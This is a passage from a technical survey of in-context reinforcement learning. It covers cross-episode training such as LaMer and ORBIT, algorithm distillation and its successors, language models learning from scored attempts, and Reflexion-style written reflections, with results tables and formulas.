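| Memory between attempts | Sokoban | MineSweeper | WebShop |
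|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts only | 34.8 | 69.5 | 89.3 |
| Reflections only | 56.4 | 80.5 | 92.8 |
| Both | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

Reflections alone worked best in every environment, perhaps because they are shorter and more focused, as Jiang and colleagues suggest. On Sokoban, LaMer with only transcripts did worse than the single-episode model with no memory. Reflections made little difference to the original model before this training. When prompted to reflect, its success rate within three attempts was 12.1% on Sokoban, 9.8% on MineSweeper and 3.5% on WebShop, compared with 12.9%, 8.6% and 2.3% without reflections.

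LaMer kept its lead on harder versions of the games. It was ahead by about 10 percentage points on Sokoban with the most boxes tested and 5 on MineSweeper with the most mines. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, both models trained on four kinds of chore and then faced two new ones. LaMer succeeded 81.0% of the time at cooling an object and putting it away, compared with 58.1% for the single-episode model. The rates for putting away two objects were 50.2% and 36.0%. All these tests involve new tasks within a familiar environment.

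### Successors in 2026

ORBIT, the cross-episode training method from Lin and colleagues that raised success on two unseen games, is simpler than LaMer. It uses complete transcripts without reflections, and its plain count of successes corresponds to *g* = 1. It also assigns credit more crudely, giving every action in a trial the same score based on how many successes the trial had compared with others on the same task. An action in the third episode therefore gets credit for a success in the first, which it cannot have caused. LaMer avoids this by crediting each action only with current and later rewards.

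The ORBIT model nevertheless began to review its failures without being told to. In one maze it noted that it had gone up from a certain square before and failed, and went right instead. After a failed first episode, it visited an average of 4.69 new squares in the second, compared with 4.11 for the model trained on single episodes and 1.64 for the original model. Most of the increase over the original model therefore also occurred with single-episode training. Larger models gained most in the third episode, and the largest, with 14 billion parameters, sometimes did worse in the first. Lin and colleagues suggest that it may have used the first episode to gather information.

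Other projects keep different things fixed across a trial. In *MAGE* (2026), a language model plays a series of games against the same opponent and writes reflections between games, so the hidden part of the task is how the opponent plays. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) trains an agent to research the same question several times, reflecting after each episode, and assigns credit to each reflection separately. After training, the agent gets no reward from the environment, so it has to improve its answer without learning whether the previous one was right.

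In *Connect the Dots* (2026), the environment stays the same while the tasks change. Between tasks, the agent has episodes in which it condenses its experience into a new context. These episodes can help only by improving performance on later tasks. The paper recommends training in environments where lessons from one task help with another, because the agent otherwise has little incentive to update its context.

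*Look Before You Leap* (2026) trains exploration more directly, alternating between updates for exploring and updates for solving tasks. Its agents explore an environment before they receive the task. In all three environments tested, these agents did better with the exploration stage than without it. Agents trained only on task success mostly gained little from exploring first, and some did worse.

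### Costs and limits

LaMer took about twice as long to train as the single-episode method with the same number of attempts, because each attempt in a trial has to wait for the one before it, while independent attempts can run in parallel. Context length is another constraint. Lin and colleagues could fit only three episodes in a context of about 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and they gave no reward to any trial that exceeded this limit. This rule penalises long exploration even when it is useful.

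Longer trials are also harder for the outer loop. Duan and colleagues compared RL² with hand-designed algorithms on small, randomly generated environments. With 10 episodes per trial, RL² scored 156.2 and the best of the others 150.2. With 100 episodes, RL² scored 1,913.7 and the best of the others 1,973.9. Practice in short trials also does not necessarily carry over to longer ones. The maze agent had trained on two episodes per trial, and when it was given five, its successful runs took slightly longer in the last three than in the second. AdA, however, continued to improve well beyond the six episodes it had trained on. LaMer and ORBIT both trained and tested with three episodes, so their results do not show how such models would use a history of fifty attempts.

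The outer loop also needs a large supply of related tasks with reliable rewards. AdA adapted better with a pool of 25 billion tasks than with one of 200 million, and the larger of two networks benefited more from the bigger pool. Lin and colleagues used only five training games and two test games, which is limited evidence that their model would learn well in unfamiliar environments generally.

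## Algorithm distillation from the training histories of other learners

Meta-reinforcement learning has to find good exploration by trial and error. *Algorithm distillation*, which Laskin and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead trains a network to imitate the recorded learning of an ordinary learner that solves many tasks by changing its weights. The trained network can then improve on new tasks without changing its own weights.

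### From training histories to a frozen learner

The method has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, the *source learner*, from scratch on each of many tasks.
2. Save the whole *learning history* of each run, meaning every observation, action and reward in order, from the first clumsy episodes to the last good ones.
3. Cut stretches of several episodes out of these histories and train a transformer to predict each action from what comes before it in the stretch.
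4. Freeze the transformer and give it a new task and an empty context. Each action it takes goes into the context, together with the resulting observation and reward. Once the context is full, the oldest steps drop out.

Let *D* again stand for the earlier episodes and *h* for the current episode so far, including the latest observation. For *N* histories of *T* steps each, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \mid D_t^{(n)}, h_t^{(n)}\big)$$

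The loss is low when the model gives high probability to the action that the source learner took, whether or not that action was good. Rewards are part of the input but do not appear in the loss.

Suppose the source learner in the four-door room avoids doors it found empty and returns to the prize once it has found it. Over many rooms, it opens each door equally often in every episode. A model that sees only the current episode can therefore do no better than give each door a probability of 1/4, which results in an average loss of 3 × ln 4 ≈ 4.16 over three episodes. A model that also sees the earlier episodes can reduce the loss to 2.56, but only by reproducing how the learner responds to its results. If the source learner improves slowly, the model has to predict actions from a policy slightly better than the one in its context.

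Laskin and colleagues' main control, *expert distillation*, uses the same transformer and equally long contexts, but its training records come from agents that have finished learning. In the four-door room, an expert opens the right door every time, so from the second episode on, the model can predict the expert perfectly by copying the previous door, without using the rewards. In a new room, such a model opens a random door and keeps opening it, so it has a 25% chance of ever finding the prize.

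Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, derive what a model with the lowest possible loss would do:

$$\pi(a \mid D, h) = \sum_{M} p(M \mid D, h)\; P_{\text{source}}(a \mid D, h, M)$$

The model averages the source learner's action probabilities over the possible tasks *M*, weighting each task by its probability given the context. If the context contains the learner's full history, those action probabilities don't depend on *M*, and the model copies the learning rule. The weights matter when the context omits part of that history.

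### Bandits, dark rooms and a water maze

In Laskin and colleagues' bandit experiment, the agent had 100 pulls on ten slot machines. The source learner was UCB, a classical algorithm that adds a bonus to the estimated value of machines it has rarely tried. The reward came from an odd-numbered machine 95% of the time during training and from an even-numbered one 95% of the time in the test. Algorithm distillation and RL² both learned well on tasks like those in training. On the reversed tasks, algorithm distillation did nearly as well as UCB and better than RL². Expert distillation did poorly on both kinds of task.

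The formula suggests that this is because UCB treats all machines alike at the start of a task, so a perfect copy of it does not favor odd-numbered machines either. RL², by contrast, is trained to maximize reward on tasks where favoring those machines increases it.

The other experiments involve finding something invisible:

| Environment | What the agent has to find | Possible tasks | Steps per episode | Source learner |
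|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | A goal square in a 9 × 9 grid | 81 | 20 | A3C, 100 parallel actors |
| Dark Key-to-Door | A key and then a door in a 9 × 9 grid | 6,561 | 50 | A3C, 100 parallel actors |
| Watermaze | A platform in a 3D arena, from images | Unlimited | 50 | DQN, 16 parallel actors |

A3C and DQN are standard reinforcement learning algorithms for training neural networks. Laskin and colleagues collected 2,000 learning histories for each grid environment and 4,000 for Watermaze. They then ran the distilled model on new tasks for up to 1,000 episodes.

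Algorithm distillation improved from episode to episode in all three environments, and in a 17 × 17 version of Dark Room that gives only one reward per episode. Its final score matched that of RL², which had practised for a billion steps in the environment itself, in the grids and came within 13% of it in Watermaze. Expert distillation stayed flat or got worse everywhere except in Key-to-Door, where the agent starts at a random square that is sometimes near the key.

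Key-to-Door is the best test of generalisation to new goals, because the training histories covered fewer than 2,000 of its 6,561 tasks and the model performed nearly optimally on tasks that were mostly new to it. This required training on many different tasks. Models trained on 18 or fewer did not learn in context, those trained on 37 to 151 learned a little, and the best were trained on 1,212 and 2,424.

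These results are weaker evidence of a general learning rule, because the tasks within each environment differ only in the location of what the agent has to find. *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's In-context RL paper*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that an agent could succeed in Dark Room by returning to the place where it was rewarded in an earlier episode and otherwise wandering about. Such an agent does learn across episodes, but only in tasks with a fixed goal. The essay proposes testing whether an agent trained on Dark Room can learn a different kind of task, such as collecting keys and unlocking boxes. Laskin and colleagues did not run such a test.

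Even the simple habit requires memory of the previous episode, which fits Laskin and colleagues' finding that near-optimal learning took a context of two to four episodes. (They place this experiment in Dark Room in the text, but in Dark Key-to-Door in the graph's caption.) A context of one episode, the length at which learning first appeared, holds the whole previous episode at the start of a new one but loses more of it with every step. In the four-door room, an agent that remembers only the previous episode finds the prize within three episodes with probability 0.67, compared with 0.58 for no memory and 0.75 for full memory.

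### Learning faster than the source learner

The distilled model needed far less experience than the source learner to reach a good score. Part of the gain comes from the parallel actors in A3C, where 100 copies of the agent act at once and one shared network learns from all of them. Laskin and colleagues saved each copy's history separately, so each history shows one agent improving at a rate that required the experience of all 100. The transformer imitates this rate of improvement using only its own experience.

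In a second experiment, Laskin and colleagues trained A3C with a single actor instead of parallel ones, on 2,048 Key-to-Door tasks for 2,000 episodes each. They kept every tenth episode, so consecutive episodes in the thinned histories were ten episodes of training apart. The distilled model again learned much faster than the A3C learner that produced the histories.

An extreme version of thinning in the four-door room shows how this is possible. If a slow source learner needs 100 episodes to settle on the right door, and the history keeps only every hundredth episode, the history contains one random door and then the right door in every later episode. When the random door is door 2 and it is empty, the next door is 1, 3 or 4, each equally often. A model trained on many such histories rules out door 2 after a single failure, because training on many rooms has taught it what one empty door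 implies. The source learner had to work that out from scratch in every room.

The same example shows the danger of thinning too much. These histories never contain two failures in a row, so nothing in training determines what the model does after its second failure. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (Beaussant and Mounsif, 2025) reports that heavy thinning makes in-context learning unstable, while light thinning takes more computation and can slow the model's learning.

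The source learner still reached a slightly higher final score, but it had a separate network for every task, while a single distilled network handled all the tasks in an environment.

### Predicting the best action instead

A model can also learn in context without ever seeing another learner improve. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT). It receives a set of past steps *D* from some task and a state *s*, and it trains to predict the best action *a*\* in that state. The loss for one example is

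$$-\log \pi_\theta(a^{*} \mid s, D)$$

The past steps can come from random play, since the label *a*\* comes from a policy that already solves the task. A model that fits this training data perfectly chooses actions with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s, D) = \sum_{M} p(M \mid D)\; \pi^{*}_{M}(a \mid s)$$

where π\* with the subscript *M* is the best policy for task *M*. DPT thus forms a belief about the task, as in algorithm distillation, but acts as an expert on that task would, rather than as a learner would.

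*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) explains that this amounts to *posterior sampling*, a general form of Thompson sampling in which the agent draws one task from its belief over possible tasks and follows the best policy for that task. Lee and colleagues prove that DPT is equivalent to posterior sampling if the model fits its training data perfectly and sees its own earlier choices within the episode. Their experiments leave out those choices, so the equivalence is only approximate in tasks with several steps.

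Posterior sampling is optimal in the four-door room, but it can fall short if the agent can also inspect. An agent that already knows the prize's location never inspects, so inspecting is never the best action in DPT's training data. The model therefore doesn't learn to inspect, even when doing so would increase the total reward over the trial. A model trained with algorithm distillation could learn to inspect from a source learner that does.

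Lee and colleagues tested DPT in a 10 × 10 Dark Room with episodes of 100 steps, using 80 goals for training and 20 for testing. Given records of random play with an average return of 1.1, DPT averaged 61.5. Algorithm distillation did worse with random records because it is trained to improve on the policy in its context rather than switch directly to the best one. Starting from an empty context, DPT also solved the tasks faster than algorithm distillation. It ended with a higher return than RL² too, but DPT was tested over 40 episodes and RL² over only the four it had trained for.

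DPT needs the best action in every training task, which is demanding because somebody has to solve those tasks first. Lee and colleagues relaxed this requirement by taking both the past steps and the action labels from agents trained with PPO, another standard algorithm. This version did about as well as the original and still beat algorithm distillation. Since both methods can learn from the same PPO runs, the result suggests that imitating each stage of a slow learner wastes some of the information in its history.

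On bandit problems, DPT outperformed the algorithm that gathered its data. In one set of problems, the machines' payouts had a shared structure that this algorithm ignored. DPT learned to use the structure and did nearly as well as an algorithm that had it built in.

### Cheaper and steadier training

Algorithm distillation first requires thousands of complete training runs to learn from. *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation* (2023) avoids this by generating artificial histories, in which a single policy acts entirely at random at first and the randomness is gradually reduced to zero. These histories look like those of a learner getting better, although reward plays no part in the improvement. However, in a Dark Room with safety costs, *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a model trained on such histories generalised poorly to environments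 unlike those in training.

Training is also unreliable because the ability to learn in context can appear late and then fade as training continues, with little change in the loss. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by building *n-gram heads* into the transformer. An n-gram head finds earlier places in the sequence where the latest item or items occurred and directs attention to what followed. In Dark Room, this can link the agent's current square to what happened after its last visit there.

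With 60 training tasks and 1,000 histories in Dark Room, Zisman and colleagues found a good model after trying just over 20 combinations of training settings, while the ordinary transformer needed more than 400. In Key-to-Door, they used 7.5 million steps of training data, a 27-fold reduction from the 204.8 million in Laskin and colleagues' single-actor experiment. A factor of ten comes from using source histories of 200 episodes instead of 2,000, so the new heads don't explain the whole reduction. They did help, though, because the ordinary transformer levelled off at a lower score on the same small dataset. Neither model could generalise from only ten goals in Dark Room.

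### Longer histories in a fixed space

A standard transformer compares every item in its context with every other, so the computation this takes grows with the square of the context's length. Laskin and colleagues chose short episodes partly for this reason and named long episodes as the method's main limitation.

Beaussant and Mounsif replaced the transformer with Mamba, a recurrent architecture whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of its input. They tested it on four simulated robot tasks with hidden targets, directions or speeds, and episodes of 50 to 200 steps. Mamba did better than a transformer of similar size on all four. Harder tasks seemed to need longer contexts, so the figure of two to four episodes may apply only to simple environments.

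Ma and colleagues' recurrent algorithm distillation (RAD), from September 2026, keeps the transformer but compresses its history. Recent steps remain in the context in full. Whenever the space for them fills up, a second transformer condenses the older material into a fixed number of learned vectors, and a gate controls how much of the previous summary to overwrite. The policy takes the summary and the most recent steps as input. The table compares RAD with ordinary algorithm distillation (AD). Each environment step takes up three tokens.

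| Environment | AD context, in tokens | RAD context, in tokens | RAD's computation per action, relative to AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit with interruption | 900 | 165 | 0.16 |
| Dark Room | 240 | 90 | 0.19 |
| Dark Key-to-Door | 300 | 216 | 0.42 |
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 1,200 | 300 | 0.07 |

RAD scored higher than AD in both grids and generally matched or exceeded it in Meta-World. In Meta-World, the uncompressed part of RAD's context holds at most 80 steps of a 100-step episode, so most information about earlier episodes has to come from the summary.

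The interrupted bandit tests memory more directly. The agent makes 50 pulls, goes through meaningless steps without reward, and then makes 50 more pulls on the same machines. AD with a short context of 150 tokens lost its early results and had to explore again. When the interruption lasted 50 steps, as in training, both RAD and long-context AD remembered the results. When it lasted 100 or 200 steps, RAD still matched UCB, but long-context AD got much worse.

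RAD is harder to train because the training signal has to pass back through a chain of compressions. It took about 60,000 updates to reach its best performance on the interrupted bandit, more than either version of AD. Ma and colleagues name training stability as a key limitation.

### What the histories do not contain

A better memory cannot make up for a poor source learner. In Key-to-Door, RAD and AD both scored below DPT, which had the best actions as labels. Ma and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the weak PPO learner that produced the histories for RAD and AD.

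Histories can also lack a behaviour altogether. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which the agent should earn reward while keeping costs, such as those from entering hazards, within a budget. In earlier tests, models distilled from a safe learning algorithm had negative returns in every episode of two running tasks and rarely reached the goal in a driving task. The source learner had trained under one fixed cost limit, so its histories did not show how to search for a hidden goal at low cost or how to act when little of the budget remains.

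Kwon and colleagues replaced the source learner with a hand-designed teacher that searches until it finds the first reward or cost, then switches to an expert policy. The teacher has only the information that will be available to the student. Models distilled from it had clearly positive returns in the running tasks and reached the goal in about 49% of final episodes in the driving task, but only 17% in a similar navigation task. Each environment also needs its own search procedure, so the approach loses much of the original method's appeal, since any learning algorithm was supposed to work as the source.

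Training histories also leave a gap if the source learner faced only unchanging tasks. A model may learn to adapt when the task or its rewards change midway if its training histories include such changes. For this reason, *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of work on changing environments, treats the choice of histories as the critical design decision.

Generalisation to very different tasks remains limited. *Vintix* (2025) applied algorithm distillation to several families of control tasks at once, using artificial histories. The model matched its demonstrators on training tasks and adapted to controlled variations of them, but *Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) reports that it did much worse on unseen tasks. The successor model was trained with DPT's objective on 209 tasks from ten domains, with 46 more held out for testing.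 On unseen tasks, its normalised scores were 63% higher than its predecessor's on Meta-World, 17% higher on a set of two-handed manipulation tasks and 4% higher on simulated locomotion. The successor also had 3.2 times as much training data, so the gains may not come from the new objective alone. Both models had expert demonstrations in their contexts during these tests, so the scores reflect how well they follow an example more than how well they learn from their own attempts.

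## Past transcripts and rewards in a language model's context

The networks in the last two sections could learn from their history because they were trained to. An ordinary language model has no such training, but it readily picks up patterns from examples in its prompt. The simplest way to test whether it can also learn from reward is to keep its earlier answers and their scores in the context and let it try again.

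### Learning categories from right-or-wrong feedback

In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) tested in-context reinforcement learning on five classification tasks. In one of them, Banking77, the model sorts messages from bank customers into 77 categories. It names a category and is told only whether that was correct. Each message is different, so the model has to learn what each category covers and can't just repeat an earlier correct answer. Each episode is a single step. Researchers call this kind of task a *contextual bandit*, a bandit problem in which the best choice depends on information the agent sees first, here the customer's message.

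The most obvious design keeps every past episode in the context, whether the model succeeded or failed. Models did not learn effectively this way. They did when the failed episodes were left out, provided that the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, was high. Without a record of its failures, a model has to rely on randomness, like the forgetful agent in the four-door room.

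Monea and colleagues' other fix randomizes the context. For each new message, a program includes each past success with a probability of 10%. The model sees a different selection every time, so its guesses vary even at an ordinary temperature. This design was more stable, and it raised the accuracy of the small model Qwen2.5-7B on Banking77 from 6.2% to 72.2%.

The model did worse with failures in its context than without them, so the failures were misleading. Even at best they could have helped only a little, since each rules out just one of 77 categories, whereas a success reveals the right one. Monea and colleagues conclude that language models struggle to learn from mistakes implicitly. Their models had to name a category immediately, with no room to reason about what had gone wrong. With random selection, some learning survived even when failures stayed in the pool.

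Removing or inverting the rewards eliminated almost all of the gain, so the system as a whole needs them. In the designs that worked best, however, a program uses the rewards to discard failures before the model reads anything, and the model then imitates a list of correct examples. Unlike in ordinary learning from examples, the model had to find these examples by guessing.

### Exploration in simple bandits

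Most of the exploration in those experiments came from randomness. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested whether models explore on purpose by giving GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a choice of five buttons. One button gave a reward 60% of the time, and each of the others did so 40% of the time.

In more than 60% of 500-round runs with the plainest prompt, GPT-4 pressed the best button only a handful of times and then never returned to it. An agent can easily get stuck like this if the best button fails on its first few presses, because an agent that then avoids the button will never learn that it is better than it looked.

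Only GPT-4 explored well, and only when it was given a hint to explore, room to reason step by step, and a summary of how often it had pressed each button and that button's average reward. When a raw list of past rounds replaced the summary, GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the second half of the run in 12% of runs, compared with 3% with the summary. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that a program can easily compute averages for five buttons, but in more complex tasks it is hard to know what to summarise.

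Newer models do better, at least in an easy version of the problem. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) again summarised the history as averages and offered three options. When the options had meaningless names, exploration was often close to that of the classical algorithm UCB1. Names that suggested an answer could make it much worse. With noise-free rewards, Qwen3-32B lost 16% of the maximum reward it could lose when the names were random strings, but 79% when the worst option was called "Highest". Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's loss rose only from 15% to 27%. Models also explored much more after negative rewards than after positive ones, even though only the differences between rewards matter in a bandit.

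### Fifty scored attempts at the same problem

In *Reward Is Enough*, presented at ICLR 2026, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that reinforcement learning emerges in language models from prompting alone. In each round of their method, the model receives the task, all its earlier answers with their scores, and a short instruction. In one version, the instruction alternates between asking for something completely different and asking for an answer that will score higher. In the other, the model chooses which of these to do. The only feedback is the score, given as a number after the word "Reward".

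One task is the Game of 24, where the player must make 24 from four numbers, using each once. In an example with 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model first adds 9 and 10 to make 19, then subtracts 13 to make 6. Both steps score 3, the top mark, because 4 and 6 can still make 24. The model then adds 4 and 6 to get 10, which scores 0. On the next attempt, a model that uses these scores should keep the first two steps and multiply 4 by 6 instead.

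The source of the scores depends on the task. In the Game of 24, GPT-4.1 both plays and rates each step. It also rates the creative writing task, which asks for four coherent paragraphs that end in four unrelated sentences. ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, supplies its own rewards. For competition mathematics, a separate reward model grades the answers.

Song and colleagues compared their method with two that give feedback in words. In Self-Refine the model criticises and revises its answer, and in Reflexion it writes a reflection on its attempt. The table also includes best-of-*k* sampling, labelled Best-of-N. The mathematics columns give results for Qwen3-32B, without its reasoning mode, on two American school competitions.

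| Method | Game of 24, % solved | ScienceWorld, best return out of 100 | AIME, % solved | HMMT, % solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 49 | 75 | – | – |
| Reflexion | 44 | 74 | 33.3 | 23.3 |
| Self-Refine | 47 | 83 | 43.3 | 16.7 |
| Scored attempts in context | 90 | 88 | 46.7 | 33.3 |

In creative writing, an automatic judge preferred the new method's passages to Reflexion's 59% of the time and to Self-Refine's 86% of the time. The mathematics results are less consistent across models. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B solved 80% of the AIME problems using the new method and 83.3% using Self-Refine, and on HMMT the new method tied with Reflexion. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so the AIME gap is a single problem.

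### More answers, earlier answers or reward?

More attempts alone don't explain the 90% result on Game of 24. Best-of-N also had 50 attempts at each problem, and Song and colleagues used a perfect answer checker to pick the best one, but it still solved only 49%. Something in the context accounts for the difference, and it could be either the scores or the earlier answers themselves. If an earlier attempt ends with 6 + 4 = 10, the model could probably switch to multiplying without being given a score of 0.

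Song and colleagues tested whether the rewards matter by changing the prompt. Performance fell when they set every reward to zero, and also when they removed the rewards and only asked for something different each time. Neither test isolates the effect of the rewards. The first gave the model false information by marking good attempts as worthless, and the second also removed the instruction to aim for higher scores.

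A better test used the abstracts of 30 papers published after GPT-4.1 mini's training data ended. Given only a paper's title, the model had to write the abstract. The reward was ROUGE recall, which measures how much of the real abstract's wording the model reproduced. The best of 1,024 independent attempts averaged 0.44, Self-Refine reached 0.45 and Reflexion 0.46. With scored attempts in its context, the model reached 0.59 after 200 rounds. Apart from the title, the scores were its only source of information about the real abstract. Part of the gain may have come from writing longer abstracts, which tends to increase recall, but learning from the scores to write more would also be learning from reward. The test did not include a run with scrambled scores, which would have shown how much the gain depended on them.

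In a separate test, Song and colleagues randomly labelled earlier answers 1 or 10 and measured attention in 2,048 of Qwen3-32B's attention heads, the components that determine which parts of the context influence the output. The label made a statistically significant difference to 29% of the heads, against 5% expected by chance. The reward therefore affects the model's attention, but the test does not show that it improves the next answer.

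*Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, by Kwon and colleagues, directly challenges the claim, finding that reversed rewards barely reduced the gain. In its main experiment, on programming problems and ScienceWorld, the model also improved about as much with random rewards or none. A second experiment fixed the context at five earlier programs and changed only their scores. In 147 of 360 combinations of a problem and a model, the model did better when it saw the programs with their true scores than when it saw no earlier programs. In only 14 of those 147 did the true scores also beat both random and reversed ones. This criterion is strict because a tie counts against the true scores, and ties are likely on problems where the model gets full marks whichever scores it sees.

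These results conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks differ in how much an old attempt reveals without its score. A model can reread its own program and spot the bug, and a ScienceWorld transcript includes the environment's replies. In Banking77, a wrong category looks much like a right one, and an invented abstract doesn't show whether it matches the real one. Reward made the clearest difference in the last two tasks. The models differed as well, so this is only a likely explanation. For tasks like programming, the evidence favours Kwon and colleagues' view that the model mostly learns from examples.

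### Reusing successful transcripts on new tasks

If a model improves mostly by imitating the transcripts in its context, it makes sense to give it good examples. *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian, 2025) describes an agent that saves the transcript of every task it completes successfully. On a new task, it retrieves the most similar transcripts before each decision. For example, when it starts looking for a plate, it might retrieve a transcript in which it found a mug. It discards failed transcripts because it would first have to work out which steps were good and which were bad.

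The agent used GPT-4o mini and began with 4 to 18 human-written examples. It practised on one set of tasks, then attempted each task in a separate test set once. The environments were the household simulation ALFWorld, database queries in InterCode-SQL, and Wordcraft, a game about combining elements. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Agent | ALFWorld | InterCode-SQL | Wordcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
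| Human examples only, one attempt | 73 | 75 | 55 |
| Human examples only, within two attempts | 87 | 78 | 62 |
| Human examples only, within three attempts | 92 | 80 | 64 |
| Own successes added, one attempt | 89 | 79 | 64 |
| Own successes, best transcripts and stores selected, one attempt | 93 | 82 | 69 |

Saving successful transcripts thus helped as much as allowing one or two extra attempts at each task. This matters most when the agent can't make a second attempt or nobody can check the first. On ALFWorld, the saved transcripts helped about as much as switching to the larger model GPT-4o, which scored 88% with only human examples. Most of the gain came from the first quarter of the practice tasks. As the store grows, the agent retrieves each new transcript less often, so adding more helps less.

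Agents that followed the same procedure ended up with stores of quite different quality, because luck in the early tasks affected the first transcripts they saved, and those transcripts shaped how they solved later tasks and what they saved next. Some successful transcripts were also harmful, because they contained a bad decision that the agent later copied.

The last row of the table includes two remedies. The first runs five agents in parallel and periodically replaces the store of the worst with a copy of the best. The second scores each transcript τ by what happened when the agent used it:

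$$Q(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i o_i\, f_i(\tau)}{\sum_i f_i(\tau)}$$

Here *f*ᵢ is the number of times the agent retrieved the transcript during task *i*, and *o*ᵢ is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed. A transcript retrieved six times in a successful task and twice in a failed one scores 0.75. Only the highest-scoring transcript for each practice task remains. This is a form of cross-episode credit because whether a transcript is kept depends on results in later episodes, although the selection changes only the store, not the model.

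Selecting for past success could also narrow what an agent tries. In their essay *Building Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Sarukkai and Zhang call this an open problem. They describe a related system that writes machine-learning code, removes near-identical solutions from its store, and prioritizes the solutions that were hardest to find.

### Context length, cost and copying

Keeping every attempt in the context gets expensive, because the model has to process all the old ones each time. If each attempt takes up *L* tokens, the old material adds up over *K* attempts to

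$$L \times \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

Fifty attempts of 1,000 tokens each add 50,000 tokens of new text but require 1.2 million tokens of rereading. Software can avoid some of this work by storing its computations for the part of the prompt that stays the same, though this helps less if the selection of episodes changes every time, as in Monea and colleagues' random design. That design instead reduces rereading by including only a tenth of past successes. Sarukkai and colleagues' agent retrieves a fixed number of examples, so the computation per decision doesn't keep growing with the store. Even with the rereading, Song and colleagues' method did better than the alternatives on ScienceWorld for the same amount of money.

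Context length also limits how many past attempts a model can learn from. Song and colleagues' method did worse when the model saw only its last three attempts. On AIME, Qwen3-32B solved 40% of problems with a context of 8,000 tokens and 46.7% with 32,000, a difference of two problems. For mathematics, the researchers had to shorten old answers to fit at least 32 of them in the context.

Seeing its earlier attempts can make a model more likely to repeat them, including the worst ones. Kwon and colleagues gave a model ten of its earlier programs for the same problem, without scores, and checked how often its new program matched one of them. The match rate was 34.3%, compared with 16.3% when the model saw no earlier programs. The rate of repeating the worst program rose from 0.7% to 3.1%, and the rate of repeating the best rose from 1.1% to 1.8%. Adding true scores lowered the rate for the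 worst program to 2.5% and raised the rate for the best to 3.0%, but the model still repeated the worst program more than three times as often as it did without seeing it.

An example prompt from Song and colleagues' ScienceWorld experiment contains the same kind of repetition. The agent has to change the state of matter of water. In one attempt it tries to "dunk cup into sink", and the environment returns a message that no known action matches. In the next attempt, with that message in its context, the agent repeats the command and gets the same message. Its total reward falls from 71 to 69.

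## Written reflections on failed attempts

One way to stop an agent from repeating its failures is to have a model read the failed transcript and write down what to change. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) built an agent around this idea in *Reflexion*.

### From a failed attempt to a lesson

Reflexion runs in a loop:

1. The *actor*, a language model, attempts the task.
2. The *evaluator* scores the transcript. Depending on the task, it is an answer key, a set of unit tests, a hand-written rule or another language model.
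3. If the attempt failed, the *reflection writer*, also a language model, reads the transcript, the score and any earlier reflections. It writes a short text about what went wrong and what to do next time.
4. The text goes into a buffer that holds one to three reflections, and the oldest drops out when the buffer is full. The environment resets, and the actor tries again with the buffer in its context.

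In one ALFWorld task, the agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. On its first attempt, it searches the drawers, then reaches desk 1, where it sees both a mug and a lamp. It picks up the mug and goes looking for a lamp at desk 2, which has none. It tries twice to use a lamp there anyway, and nothing happens.

In its reflection, the agent concludes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It notes that the lamp was on desk 1 and plans to go there first. On the second attempt, it goes straight to desk 1, takes the mug, turns on the lamp and succeeds.

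The diagnosis looks wrong, because the agent again took the mug before it used the lamp. Its real mistake was leaving desk 1 when it had everything it needed. Knowing where the lamp was in this particular room did help, and the location was still correct because the reset had put the lamp back there.

### The original results

These results come from 2023 and from models that are now several generations old.

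| Benchmark | Agent without reflections | Its success rate | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 134 household tasks | Same agent, reset and retried | about 75% | 97% |
| HotPotQA, 100 questions, GPT-4 with Wikipedia search | Same agent | 39% | 51% |
| HumanEval, Python functions, GPT-4 | One sample per problem | 80.1% | 91.0% |

The ALFWorld comparison is the most informative because its baseline agent retries tasks without memory of earlier attempts. That agent stopped improving between its sixth and seventh attempts, while Reflexion kept solving additional tasks over 12 consecutive attempts.

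HotPotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. After each attempt, a program checks the answer against the key and reports the result to the agent, so the 51% is a success rate over several graded attempts. Without reflections, the agent never correctly answered a question on a retry after failing it the first time. In a version where the agent received the relevant text, reflections added 8 percentage points over just keeping the last transcript in the context.

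The HumanEval comparison is weaker, because Reflexion could revise each program several times and the baseline had one try. Reflexion couldn't use the official tests, though, and relied on up to six that it wrote itself. A better control used the 50 hardest problems, translated into Rust. GPT-4 solved 60% of them in one try, 60% with its own tests but no reflections, and 68% (four more problems) with both.

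On WebShop, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts because the agent showed no sign of improvement and its reflections were unhelpful. They suggest the task needs more varied search queries than the agent produced.

### How far a reflection resembles a gradient

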